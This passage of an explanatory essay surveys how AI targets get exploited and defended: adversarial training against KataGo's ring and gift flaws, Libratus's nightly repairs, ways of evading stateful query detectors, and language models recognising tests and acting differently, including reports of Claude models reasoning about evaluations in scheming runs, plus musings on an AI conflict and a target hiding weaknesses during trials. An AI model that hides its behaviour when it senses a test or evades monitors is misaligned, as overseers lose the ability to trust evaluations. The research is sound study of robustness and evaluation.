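The left side is the player's regret, the amount by which the best single throw would have outperformed what the player did. The right side is smallest when η = √(2 ln 3 / T), which makes it √(2T ln 3). Whatever the attacker throws, one of the three throws would beat it, one would tie and one would lose, so the totals for the three throws always add up to 0 and the best is at least 0. The player's expected loss is therefore at most √(2T ln 3), which is about 47 points over 1,000 rounds and 469 over 100,000. The bound per round falls from 0.047 to 0.0047, while the frozen player keeps losing 0.25 per round.

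The bound holds even if the attacker knows the rule and calculates the learner's probabilities before every throw. If the learner starts with the frozen player's preference for rock, the bound rises only slightly, to about 53 over 1,000 rounds. An attacker who keeps throwing paper does far worse. With the learning rate above, that attacker gains about one point over the first eight rounds and then starts to lose, because the learner has shifted towards scissors.

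### Why the bound does not cover Go or open conflict

Hedge works here because there are only three throws to track. With N options the bound becomes √(2T ln N), and in Go an option is a complete strategy that names a move for every position. With only two candidate moves in each of Go's 10^172 or so positions, N would be 2^(10^172), and the learner could lose every one of its first 10^172 games without exceeding the bound. A Go program also could not keep the totals, because they include what the unused options would have earned. Anyone can see this after a round of rock-paper-scissors, but after a game of Go nobody knows how the opponent would have answered different moves.

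Games that last many moves also weaken the guarantees that any learning rule can have. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) gives an example in which two players each make H binary choices, and the learner scores only if its last choice matches the opponent's. The opponent picks a new random sequence for every game, so the learner can expect to match half the time. But after a thousand games with long sequences, someone could write a strategy in hindsight that recognises each game from its opening choices and gets every last choice right. The learner's regret therefore keeps growing in proportion to the number of games until that number approaches 2^H. This rules out a general guarantee of low regret, but it doesn't mean that every learner is exploitable, because matching half the time is the best anyone can guarantee in this game.

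KataGo's developers can still retrain it on games it has lost. Retraining might help a great deal, but no theorem limits how much KataGo would lose in the meantime.

In an open conflict, most of the assumptions behind the bound do not hold. The bound limits total losses over many rounds with equal stakes and allows a target to lose dozens of them, but an AI that loses power in the first round may not get another. Neither side has a complete list of the other's options. One side's gain also need not equal the other's loss, since both could prefer a settlement to a destructive fight, and this matters even when the game is small and the learner uses Hedge.

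### Exploiting a learner through its learning

An attacker who knows how the target learns can exploit the learning. Against the Hedge player in rock-paper-scissors, the attacker can repeat the sequence paper, rock, scissors. The paper earns nothing on average, but it makes the player favour scissors slightly, so the rock that follows earns about η/3. The rock makes the player favour paper, so the scissors earn about 2η/3. The player's totals then return to 0, and the loop can start again. Each loop gains about η, which adds up to about 16 points over 1,000 rounds and 156 over 100,000. A person would probably notice the pattern, but Hedge does not detect it because it compares its results only with those of constant throws.

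*No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows that such gains occur across a large family of learning rules that includes Hedge. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, an attacker who plays well earns between T·v and T·v plus the learner's regret. The paper proves that an attacker who knows the learning rule can often extract a share of that regret that doesn't vanish as the game gets longer. If the learner sets its learning rate well, this gain is of order √T. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026), by the same researchers, finds that under certain conditions the gain is still of order √T when the learner's information about its payoffs contains errors. Even so, the gain per round shrinks towards zero, so in zero-sum games a learner with low regret remains much better off than a frozen player with a flaw.

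Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove this ceiling for constant-sum games, where the two payoffs always add up to the same number. If the learner's regret per round goes to zero in such a game, no attacker can average noticeably more per round than it could earn by publicly committing to a strategy and letting the learner choose its best reply. In some other games an attacker can, as in their example below. The attacker chooses the row and receives the first number, the learner chooses the column and receives the second, and ε is a small positive number.

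| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The benchmark is 0. If the attacker commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner replies with Middle and the attacker gets −2. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0 whichever column the learner plays.

Against Hedge, the attacker can earn about 1 per round by playing Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second. During the first half, the learner settles on Left and the attacker gets 0. After the switch, Left's total soon falls below zero. Middle is now the best reply, but the learner still counts its large first-half losses, which take the whole second half to make up. Until then Right has the highest total, at 0, so the learner plays it and the attacker collects 2 in nearly every round. The learner still ends with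 almost no regret, because no single column would have earned it noticeably more than 0 over the whole game.

The trick works on learners that favour whichever action has the best total so far. Deng and colleagues prove that a stricter kind of learner prevents it, one that would not have done noticeably better by replacing every use of one action with another. Here such a learner would detect that Middle would have done better in the rounds in which it played Right. How much learning protects a target therefore depends on the learning rule and the game.

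If the learning rule stays fixed, these attacks are again a single-player problem, but a larger one, because the state now includes the learner's memory. In the game above, the state is the three running totals, and the attacker steers them to a place where the learner will make poor choices. Deng and colleagues describe the best attack as the solution to a control problem of this kind, but leave open how to solve it in general. Practising the attack also takes longer, because each trial covers the learner's whole history from the starting point, rather than a single game as with a frozen Go program. To repeat a trial, the attacker must reset the learner's memory to that starting point.

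### Replaying one human champion

In the online discussion of February 2023, one participant imagined doing this to a person. A program plays a Go professional, travels back in time to play the same professional on the same day, and repeats this millions of times. A good amateur then studies the results for a mistake that the professional makes reliably. Another participant proposed a version without time travel, in which the champion forgets each game as soon as it ends.

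The champion in this story can still think during a game and notice something odd, but the replays prevent learning between games. The program therefore faces a problem like the one the adversary faced with KataGo. The lack of known exploits against champions does not prove that they have none, because nobody has searched for one under comparable conditions.

It gives no evidence that the search would succeed at Go. The participant who proposed it thought the professional might turn out to have a blind spot, "Or maybe not, who knows." Another pointed out that champions vary their moves, so the games would not repeat exactly. This variation alone would not stop a search, since a Markov decision process can include chance, but a weak tendency could take many games to detect. A professional might also recognize the danger during the game, which KataGo's search often failed to do.

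Even if the search succeeded, the exploit would help the amateur only until the real champion recognised it. That might be enough for one win, but for a long match the amateur would need several different exploits, or one that the champion could not avoid even after recognising it.

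## What happened when the target was changed?

Unlike a human champion, KataGo can stop losing to a trick only if someone retrains it. David Wu has retrained it repeatedly since the attack, and other researchers have hardened it by different means and then attacked the hardened versions. People have also played poker and chess matches against programs that changed while the players were looking for weaknesses.

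### KataGo's retraining

From mid-December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which the cyclic exploit was already under way. KataGo played both sides of these games instead of facing the adversary. The games gave KataGo examples of a ring of stones running out of liberties, which hardly ever happens when it plays itself from an empty board. Wu kept the share small to preserve KataGo's strength in normal games. It later grew to a few tenths of a percent, as online players found more kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged.

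The old adversary's win rate fell slowly, over several hundred million steps of KataGo's training. Wang and colleagues found that against the network of 17 May 2023, it won none of 50 games when KataGo used 32 visits, and 119 of 2,050 (6%) when KataGo played without search. To see what retraining had changed inside the network, they also used one of their pairs of positions, in which one position has a closed ring and the other a broken ring. In the original network, the two positions produced similar activity in the 25th layer but very different activity in a few channels of the 26th. Retraining had altered those channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did. This suggests that retraining changed how KataGo processes rings, and did more than teach it to avoid certain moves.

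The retrained networks could still be beaten. Wang and colleagues trained the old adversary against them for another 1,155 GPU-days, about half the compute used in its original training. It then won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits, again by capturing rings, though it built them slightly differently. The original attack had reached 65% at 4,096 visits after 750 GPU-days, starting from random weights, so KataGo had become harder to exploit. Wang and colleagues thought that much more of this retraining might make an attack require too much compute to carry out.

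### The gift exploit and the larger rings

Tseng and colleagues tested KataGo after a year of this retraining. They trained the May 2023 adversary for another 1,098 GPU-days. Against the strongest network of December 2023, it then won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

They started another adversary from an early stage of the original one's training, before it had settled on rings, hoping it would find something new. It found what they call the gift exploit, which relies on Go's superko rule against moves that recreate an earlier position of the whole board. The adversary arranges its stones so that KataGo gives it two stones and needs to capture one back. The recapture would repeat an earlier position, so KataGo cannot make it, and a group of the adversary's stones that had looked dead survives. After 1,697 GPU-days of training, the adversary won 91% of games against KataGo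 at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which Tseng and colleagues estimate that this version of KataGo becomes superhuman.

The mistake is odd, because KataGo had trained under superko rules and its network receives an input that marks the moves they forbid. KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a forum post about these experiments, reported that the network's predictions in such positions stay the same when the superko rule changes. Similar shapes occur fairly often in real games and are nearly always harmless, so the network had probably learned to treat them all as harmless. The developer also explained that deeper search protects KataGo better here than against rings because the trouble is only two or three moves away.

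In February 2024, Wu added positions from both adversaries to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained the May 2023 ring adversary against the patched KataGo. After only 293 GPU-days, it used bigger, oblong rings to win 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

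The three attacks with rings on retrained versions of KataGo took 1,155, 1,098 and 293 GPU-days, although KataGo had received more retraining each time. Tseng and colleagues don't think KataGo had become easier to attack. They guess that the December 2023 adversary learned slowly because it worked through a long series of opponents and happened to settle on a narrow kind of ring that was hard to improve. Still, the figures don't support the hope that each further month of retraining would make the next attack require more compute.

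The adversary with the larger rings also beat the December 2023 network, winning 35% of games at 65,536 visits, more than the adversary trained for that network had won. The flaw apparently existed before the February patch, which fixed related flaws but not this one.

KataGo's developer gave a plausible reason in the same discussion: self-play covers very few of the possible fights around a ring. These fights vary in the size of the ring, the safety of the stones inside it, the number of liberties each group has, and much else, so the number of combinations is enormous. An adversary that finds one case that works gains little by looking for others, so each adversary exploits one or two and leaves the rest undiscovered. The forum discussion of February 2023 did not settle whether KataGo had one or two bugs or a practically endless supply, but the number involving rings, at least, looks very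 large.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu had been careful not to weaken KataGo. Tseng and colleagues were willing to give up some of its ordinary strength, and trained it much more heavily against attacks, in nine rounds:

1. The defender starts from the previous round's version of KataGo. It plays 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself.
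2. When its win rate against that adversary stops rising, the researchers freeze it.
3. The adversary trains against the frozen defender until it wins most games at a chosen search depth or uses up its computing budget.
4. The next round begins with the new adversary.

The defender always learned quickly. With 256 visits, it soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training on, and with a little search it also kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds. But its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though amateurs can beat these adversaries. In the ninth round, the longest, its win rate stayed around 97% throughout.

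The adversaries had more trouble, and those from the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds did badly as soon as the defender used 16 visits. Tseng and colleagues think these adversaries had got stuck or trained too briefly, though the defenders from those rounds may instead have been close to safe. The ninth adversary beat every defender, including those three, at 4,096 visits. Against the final defender it won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, although it had trained against at most 512.

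All nine adversaries captured rings. Their attacks differed mainly in the stones inside the ring, which might form a large living group in one round and a tiny one in another. A person who knows how to stop one of these attacks would almost certainly know how to stop the others, but the defender had to learn each variation nearly from scratch.

The final defender did better against adversaries that had not taken part in the nine rounds, but only when it searched deeply. The fresh adversary described earlier did well at 512 visits but rarely won at 4,096. Another, which started from the finished 2022 adversary, needed only 211 GPU-days of training to win 91% of games at 512 visits, but it won 5% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues do not conclude that the defender is safe at high visits. The 2022 adversary had improved suddenly after a long plateau, and the ninth adversary's results show that usable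 flaws remained.

The nine rounds of hardening also made KataGo weaker at normal Go. With 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo beat the final defender in 66% of games.

### Networks of a different design

KataGo used convolutional networks, which build up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that this design might explain the trouble with rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore built a Go program around a vision transformer, a kind of network that can directly combine information from any parts of the board, however far apart.

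Tseng and colleagues trained the transformer by self-play for 563 GPU-days, a small fraction of KataGo's training. They estimate that it matches the best humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. It still lost a few games to the 2022 adversary, which had never trained against it. After about 409 more GPU-days of training against the transformer, that adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again with rings. Convolution alone therefore does not cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only itself meets an opponent that makes the same misjudgements. They leave open whether a much deeper transformer would do better.

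Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *ResTNet*, reported a more encouraging result for a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. (Neither Wu is KataGo's developer.) They trained this network and a purely convolutional one on a million games by strong amateurs, then had the 2022 adversary play 30 games from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring, 720 games in all. The adversary succeeded in 70% of the games against the convolutional network and 24% of those against the mixed one. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues), the version published in 2025, gave the same figures.

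The mixed network evidently judges these rings better. But the 2022 adversary is a fixed attack, and it had also lost all 50 games against the retrained KataGo in May 2023, shortly before a retrained version of the adversary won almost half. Neither version of the ResTNet work trained a new adversary against the mixed network, so the 24% shows how well one old exploit works, not how exploitable the network is. Starting with the ring on the board also skips the part of the game where the adversary must lure its opponent into building one.

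KataGo itself has moved to transformers. The project released its first version to support them on 29 July 2026 and had uploaded the first transformer networks to its main training run by 25 August. The strongest network in that run also appears, from its name, to be a transformer. Nobody seems to have published a test of these networks against cyclic attacks. Their high ratings come from games against other KataGo networks, none of which were trained to exploit them, so the ratings are little evidence of whether the flaw is gone.

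The table gives the results of the newly trained adversaries. The last column compares each adversary's total training, including that of the network it started from, with its target's training.

| Target | Adversary | New training, in GPU-days | Win rate, at the target's visits | Total training, as a share of the target's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Rings, continued from 2022 | 1,155 | 47% at 4,096; 17.5% at 100,000 | 13% |
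| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 1,697 | 91% at 512 | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Rings, continued from May 2023 | 1,098 | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger rings, continued from May 2023 | 293 | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Final defender of the nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 5,114 over nine rounds | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| Final defender of the nine rounds | Fresh adversary | 1,237 | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
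| Final defender of the nine rounds | Continued from 2022 | 211 | 91% at 512; 5% at 4,096 | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Continued from 2022 | 409 | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

The shares for the final defender count the earlier adversaries' training as part of the defender's. Without it, the ninth adversary's share would be 33% instead of 26%. The transformer's figure is so high because the transformer's own training was short.

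### Cheap patches and frozen victims

In all of these experiments, the defender changed first, and the attacker then trained against a version that no longer learned from its losses. The experiments show that an attacker can find a new exploit after the target has changed, but not that it could have found one while the target was learning from the attack.

One attack came slightly closer to that. While training the ring adversary for December 2023, Tseng and colleagues kept replacing its opponent with the latest KataGo network over several months, and the adversary kept up. But Wu was training those networks on older ring positions, not on this adversary's games. When Wu added the adversary's positions the following February, its win rate soon collapsed.

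The computing used in the nine rounds suggests that a target that responded could make things very difficult for an attacker. The nine attacks took 5,114 GPU-days in total, 18 times as many as the 282 used by the nine defences. The ratio is about the same without the ninth attack, which no defence answered, and the first defence, which answered the original adversary. The defence that took the least computing needed 8 GPU-days to deal with an adversary that had taken 273 to train. The next adversary took 1,195, although Tseng and colleagues think a better choice of practice opponents could have saved about 420 of these.

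If KataGo could have trained on its losses during an attack, it might have fixed each flaw before the adversary learned to exploit it reliably. But the adversary might also have learned to switch between many kinds of ring faster than KataGo could learn to handle them, a real possibility given that KataGo failed to generalise from one ring to the next. Tseng and colleagues mention defences that update the victim alongside its attackers as an idea for future work, so the question remains open.

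The 18-to-1 ratio is also partly a product of the set-up. The defender began each round with a finished copy of the adversary, which it could play any number of times while the adversary learned nothing. These were the same advantages the attacker had over the defender. A defender that had seen only a few lost games would have less to train on. Wu's first round of retraining, which used hand-written positions and a tiny share of the training games, took months to have its full effect.

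GPU-days measure computation rather than elapsed time, so an attacker with twenty times the defender's hardware could keep pace. The defender can patch an exploit only after someone notices it, which is too late if the first loss is decisive.

### Libratus

The best-known attempt to exploit a program while it was being repaired took place in poker. In January 2017, four professionals played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Libratus, a program that Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm had built at Carnegie Mellon University. They played heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game in which a player may bet any amount up to all their chips. The professionals, Dong Kim, Jason Les, Jimmy Chou and Daniel McAulay, shared $200,000 according to their results. Kim and Les had been on the team that beat an earlier Carnegie Mellon program, Claudico, in 2015.

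To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers dealt every hand twice, in separate rooms. The cards one professional received in one room went to Libratus in the other, where it played against a teammate of that professional. Both players started each hand with 200 big blinds.

The four compared notes every day and looked for weaknesses, partly by betting unusual amounts. Such bets could expose errors because Libratus had worked out its basic strategy in advance for a limited set of bet sizes. If an opponent made a bet outside that set early in a hand, Libratus treated it as a nearby size from the set, and its reply could be slightly wrong. A player who found a large enough gap between sizes could exploit it repeatedly. Later in a hand, Libratus calculated a new strategy for the exact bet, so these gaps mattered less.

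Each night, a supercomputer went through the professionals' bets, ranked the gaps they had exposed in Libratus's strategy, and calculated proper replies for the top three. Brown and Sandholm stress in their 2018 *Science* article on the match that these repairs would work against any opponent. Libratus used the four players' bets only to decide which missing parts of its strategy to fill in first, not to model the players.

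Libratus won $1,766,250 in chips. All four professionals lost, Kim about $86,000 and Les about $880,000. Libratus won an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand, roughly a fifth of what a player loses by folding every time. Brown and Sandholm estimated the chance of such a result by luck at about 1 in 5,000. Chou said afterwards that the team had been hopeful for the first few days, but whenever they found a weakness, it had disappeared by the next day. Kim said it felt like playing someone who could see his cards, though he was not accusing anyone of cheating.

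Chou's account fits the nightly repairs, but luck could have given the same impression. The significance level implies that the average result per hand over the whole match had a standard error of about 0.04 big blinds. Each professional played about 1,500 hands a day, one eightieth of the total, so the standard error for one player's day was at least √80 times as large, or about 0.36 big blinds. Many tricks that seemed to work one day would have seemed to stop working the next, even without repairs. The players could also watch how Libratus responded to a particular bet, which is better evidence than a day's winnings, so their impression was probably not all luck.

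Nobody played a comparable match against Libratus with the repairs switched off, so we don't know how much the repairs contributed. The professionals also had no copy of Libratus to practise on and played only 30,000 hands each, while KataGo's adversary played a million games. Under these conditions, Libratus might have beaten them even without the repairs.

Libratus's weaknesses were also easier to repair than KataGo's. A bet outside the set Libratus had prepared for is obvious as soon as an opponent makes it, so its builders knew in advance what kind of gap to look for and could let a program rank the examples. KataGo's mistakes are not obvious when they happen, so someone has to work out afterwards where it went wrong.

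### Two chess matches with opposite terms

Human players have faced chess programs under different match terms. In October 2002, the world champion Vladimir Kramnik played eight games in Bahrain against Deep Fritz, a commercial program. Kramnik had received a copy several months earlier, and the developers had frozen the program's code before the match. If a game went past 56 moves, he could adjourn it overnight and analyse the position with his copy.

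Kramnik used these advantages well at first. He exchanged queens early and steered for quiet positions, where long-term planning counts for more than calculation, and won the second and third games. He then lost the fifth through a blunder and the sixth after sacrificing a piece for an attack that failed. Deep Fritz had not adapted to his approach, and Kramnik knew how to beat it, but he could not keep doing so over eight games. The match ended 4–4.

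Garry Kasparov had much worse terms against IBM's Deep Blue in New York in May 1997. He had no practice copy, and IBM did not show him the program's recent games, while its team could study hundreds of his. The rules also let the team change Deep Blue between games, and its members said they had done so to correct weaknesses the match exposed. Kasparov won the first game but lost the second and sixth, and lost the match 3½–2½. A year earlier he had beaten a previous version 4–2.

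The results are weak evidence that a practice copy and a frozen opponent help, because the players were different and the matches were short. Deep Blue ran on special hardware and examined about 200 million positions a second, many times more than Deep Fritz. Kasparov also resigned the second game in a position that later analysis showed was a draw, a mistake unrelated to the match terms.

Kramnik played a newer version of Deep Fritz in Bonn in 2006. He again had a copy in advance, and during the match the developers could change only the opening book, the program's store of prepared first moves. He lost 4–2 without winning a game, and in one of his two losses he overlooked a checkmate in one move.

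## What if trials are limited and the target can notice them?

Kramnik had eight games in which to beat Deep Fritz, and Kasparov had six against Deep Blue. KataGo's adversary had about a million, and a loss used up only computing time. Each game began on an empty board, but the adversary kept what it had learned from earlier ones. KataGo kept no record of its opponents, so it could not detect a repeat opponent, and the rules of Go gave it no way to penalize one.

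### What a trial costs

Suppose each trial has the same chance p of finding a working exploit, whatever happened in the trials before it. All N trials then fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the attacker succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each trial's chance of success, p, is 1/10,000, the same as guessing a four-digit PIN at random, 100 trials give the attacker about a 1% chance of succeeding at least once. An even chance takes about 6,900 trials, and a 99% chance takes about 46,000. If the attacker can keep trying without consequence, a small p only delays success.

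A cash machine doesn't allow 46,000 guesses. Suppose that each trial also carries a chance d that the target shuts the attacker out for good, and write S for the chance that the attacker ever succeeds. The first trial succeeds with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − d), it fails but leaves the attacker free to try again, with the same prospects as at the start. So S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)·S, and solving for S gives

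S = p / (p + d − pd)

With p still at 1/10,000 and d at 1/100, S is about 1%, however long the attacker is willing to wait. d would have to fall to about 1/10,000 for an even chance of success, and to about 1/1,000,000 for a 99% chance. When p and d are both small, S depends almost entirely on their ratio, so halving the risk of each trial helps as much as doubling its chance of success.

Exclusion matters less if the attacker can return under another name. If each name has about a 1% chance of success, 70 names give an even chance of at least one success, and 460 give a 99% chance.

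### Learning from failure

Both formulas treat trials as independent, which is crude because most attackers learn from their failures. Even a thief who just avoids repeating wrong guesses is certain to find a four-digit PIN within 10,000 tries. KataGo's adversary learned much more than that from a lost game, so its chance of success rose as it trained.

Learning speeds up a search when trials are unlimited and go unnoticed, but a search that depends on learning is easier to interrupt. Suppose an exploit takes 1,000 trials to develop, each building on the last, and d is 1/100. The attacker completes all of them unnoticed with probability 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If the trials were instead independent and success took 1,000 attempts on average, the attacker would succeed about 9% of the time, because success sometimes comes early by luck.

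This changes if a banned attacker can keep what it learned and return, or pass it on to a successor. The same search then takes only about ten replacements, so a ban gives the defender little protection.

### Image classifiers that watch for probing

Computer-security researchers have measured how easily a target can notice probing, using image classifiers like those that companies run on their own servers. The attacker wants the classifier to label a photo of a dog as a truck after changes so slight that a person would hardly notice them. The attacker can submit any image but sees only the label. The usual attacks submit thousands of slightly altered copies and use the labels to work out which changes bring the image closer to the goal. These copies make the attack easy to notice, because ordinary users rarely send thousands of nearly identical pictures.

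Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector on this observation. It works on each account separately:

1. A neural network turns every submitted image into 256 numbers, with similar pictures getting similar numbers, and the detector stores them.
2. For each new image, the detector finds the 50 most similar earlier ones and averages their distances from it.
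3. If the average falls below a threshold, the detector reports an attack and clears its history, and the provider closes the account.

The researchers set the threshold so that 0.1% of harmless images, sent in random order, would cause a false alarm.

Two standard attacks still succeeded every time. One set off an average of 288 detections in about 14,700 queries, and the other 6,377 in about 325,000. Both work out to one detection every 51 queries. The detector can't flag queries more often than that, because it needs 50 earlier images for comparison and starts afresh after each detection. An attacker would have to open hundreds or thousands of accounts to alter a single picture.

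Chen and colleagues then tried to get past their own detector by disguising the queries. For example, they changed the brightness of each image or passed it through a network that changed its appearance but usually not its label. The most successful disguise worked 76% of the time and set off 97 detections, about one every 138 queries.

They also estimated what it would take to avoid all 97 with a single account, assuming the attacker knew which queries would set off the alarm. If the provider stores queries for 100 hours, the attacker can wait for them to expire, but producing one altered image then takes more than a year. If the provider instead stores the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can push them out with random images. At a commercial service's prices, this raises the cost of the attack from about $20 to about $1,500. The provider can also delay closing an account, so that the attacker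 can't tell which query set off the alarm.

Closing accounts does not stop an attacker who has many of them and carries progress from one to the next. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) tested the 2019 detector against such attackers, with the classifier refusing only the queries the detector flagged. Between 78% and 100% of the attacks succeeded, because the detector flagged fewer than 2% of the queries.

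Li and colleagues' own system, Blacklight, compares each query with recent queries from all accounts. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, uses a secret key to convert short stretches of the image into code numbers, and keeps 50 of these numbers as a fingerprint. If more than half of them match the fingerprint of an earlier image, the classifier returns no answer. In tests of five attacks, Blacklight detected four after 2 to 7 queries on average and flagged at least 95% of their queries. It detected the fifth, which starts from a very different picture, after 19 to 48 queries. None of the attacks succeeded within 100,000 queries. Without Blacklight, the median attack on a classifier of small photos needed between 760 and about 6,400 queries.

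In the formulas, Blacklight lowers p and leaves d unchanged. The attacker can keep trying indefinitely, but most of its trials yield no information. Li and colleagues also simulated a patient attacker, which stops whenever Blacklight rejects a query and waits for Blacklight to delete its stored fingerprints. With one deletion a day, the fastest attack would take about three years.

### False alarms and better disguises

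Blacklight's false-alarm rate in these tests was below 0.1%. At 0.1%, a service that receives a million harmless queries a day would flag a thousand of them. Refusing a query does a harmless user little damage, but closing the user's account does more, so a target that responds harshly needs stronger evidence of an attack.

A detector that flags only closer matches between images raises fewer false alarms but misses more attacks. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) proves an upper limit on the detection rate that falls as the permitted false-alarm rate falls. In the paper's experiments with Blacklight and a similar system, catching more of the attack queries always meant more false alarms.

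An attacker can exploit this by making its queries less alike. They are then less likely to be detected, but the attacker also learns less from them. Hooda and colleagues found that the more widely spaced the queries were, the worse the attacker's estimate of how to change the image.

False-alarm rates also depend on what harmless users send. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) mixed attacks into a stream of 5,000 ordinary photos and 2,000 stills from camera footage, many of which look nearly the same. At its default settings, Blacklight wrongly flagged on average 31% of the harmless images in the tests with small photos and 42% in those with larger ones. Most of the wrongly flagged images were camera stills. Retuning removed the false alarms, but Blacklight then caught only 67% and 54% of the attack queries, respectively.

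After finding a group of similar images, Lee and colleagues' new detector also checks how the classifier's confidence changes from one image to the next. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so each confidence value tends to depend on the ones before it, which is mostly not the case for a series of camera stills. The detector caught nearly all attack queries, with average false-alarm rates of 0% for small photos and 6% for larger ones.

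Lee and colleagues also found that changing one random pixel in every short stretch of the image gets past Blacklight, because the code numbers no longer match. An older technique they tested first probes the detector to learn how much noise will hide a query. With it, two attacks on the classifier of larger photos got past Blacklight 35% and 55% of the time. Blacklight's perfect record in 2020 covered only the attacks and disguises that its makers tried. A detector with fixed rules is also a frozen target, and attackers can search it for flaws. None of the attacks beat the new detector within 50,000 queries, but Lee and colleagues do not rule out that another attack could.

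Some attackers would escape all of these detectors. One could prepare the attack without querying the target and submit only the finished image. The detectors are also designed for an attacker who wants a particular picture mislabelled. An attacker who will accept any mistake can send pictures that don't resemble each other until the classifier gets one wrong. The classifier that Chen and colleagues used was right 92% of the time, so p is 8% and the search takes about 13 pictures on average. The formula for independent trials fits well here, because nothing the attacker learns from one picture helps with the next.

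### Watching for probes in Go

Tseng and colleagues name this kind of defence as a possible route to a robust Go program but did not test it. The attackers of KataGo practised on their own copies, but this defence would work only if attackers had to practise on a server that the defender controls.

Such a server would probably notice an opponent that played hundreds of thousands of games and kept giving away most of the board. But similarity between games would be weaker evidence of an attack than similarity between images. An attacker altering a photo has to stay close to the original, while a Go adversary can build its trap in many different positions. Honest players also repeat memorised openings. Even if the server noticed the attack, KataGo would still be unable to save its stones. The server could stop the practice games, or someone could retrain KataGo on them.

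### Misleading answers

KataGo's network gives the same output for a position regardless of who asks or why. A target that recognised a probe could give a false answer instead. Li and colleagues considered having Blacklight's classifier return carefully biased labels to mislead the attacker and perhaps help identify it. They chose to refuse the queries instead, because false answers take more computing and record-keeping, and because the defender might give the attacker a correct answer by mistake.

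A simpler defense is for the provider to round its classifier's confidence scores or add noise to them. Lee and colleagues point out that this easily defends against attacks that rely on those scores. Attacks that use only the label still work, but they need a great many similar queries.

False answers can do more harm to an attacker than refusals, because the attacker at least knows that a refused trial produced nothing. Suppose a real exploit appears in one trial in 10,000 and the target fakes a weakness in one trial in 100. Only about 1% of the apparent exploits are then real. If the attacker can check each one safely, the fakes only waste its time. If it can check one only by using it in the real attack, and a failure ends the attack, its chance of success is about 1%. That is the same as with a 1/100 chance of exclusion per trial, even though the target never refuses a query or closes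 an account during the search.

A target could also hide real weaknesses during trials and show them only in the actual contest. To do either of these things on purpose, it has to be able to tell a trial from the contest.

### Models that recognise a test

Language models can often tell whether they are in a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally, and scored the transcript by the share of answers that pointed to a test. On the main measure, the models gave a randomly chosen test a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each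 company did best. An earlier benchmark, by Needham and others in 2025, had put the best result at 83% overall and 95% for transcripts of models working as agents.

The share of tests a model recognises depends on how many false alarms it accepts, so these figures do not mean that it recognises 89% of them. If the scores for tests and for real conversations followed two bell curves of equal width, a model at 89% could recognise about 28% of tests while mistaking 1% of real conversations for tests. Even that rate would be a problem for an attacker who needs many trials. If the model had an independent 28% chance of recognising each trial, the attacker would get through ten trials unnoticed only about 4% of the time.

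The benchmark measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, but there is also some evidence that they notice tests unprompted and act on it. *EvalDetectBench* cites a 2025 finding by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of runs that involved scheming. It also cites Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated recognition of tests rose from 20% to 80% over its training. In other experiments from 2025, researchers strengthened or weakened a model's internal signal of being in a test, and its safety-related behaviour changed.

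Someone who tests a model cannot rely on it to reveal that it has noticed. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models whose weights are public. They compared each model's internal activity when a prompt said it was talking to a real user with its activity when a prompt said it was talking to an evaluator, then used the difference as a signal to look for with other prompts. In all six models, at the best layer of the network, the signal distinguished honesty-test questions from ordinary conversations with a score above 70% on the measure used above, though this may partly reflect differences in style between the two. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the test questions contained no sign that it suspected a test, and the strength of the internal signal hardly predicted which answers would contain one.

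Testers can try to make their tests look like real use, for instance by having the model under test rewrite the last reply in a real conversation. *EvalDetectBench* found that traces of the model that wrote the original conversation still affected the scores, even when the rewriting covered the last nine messages.

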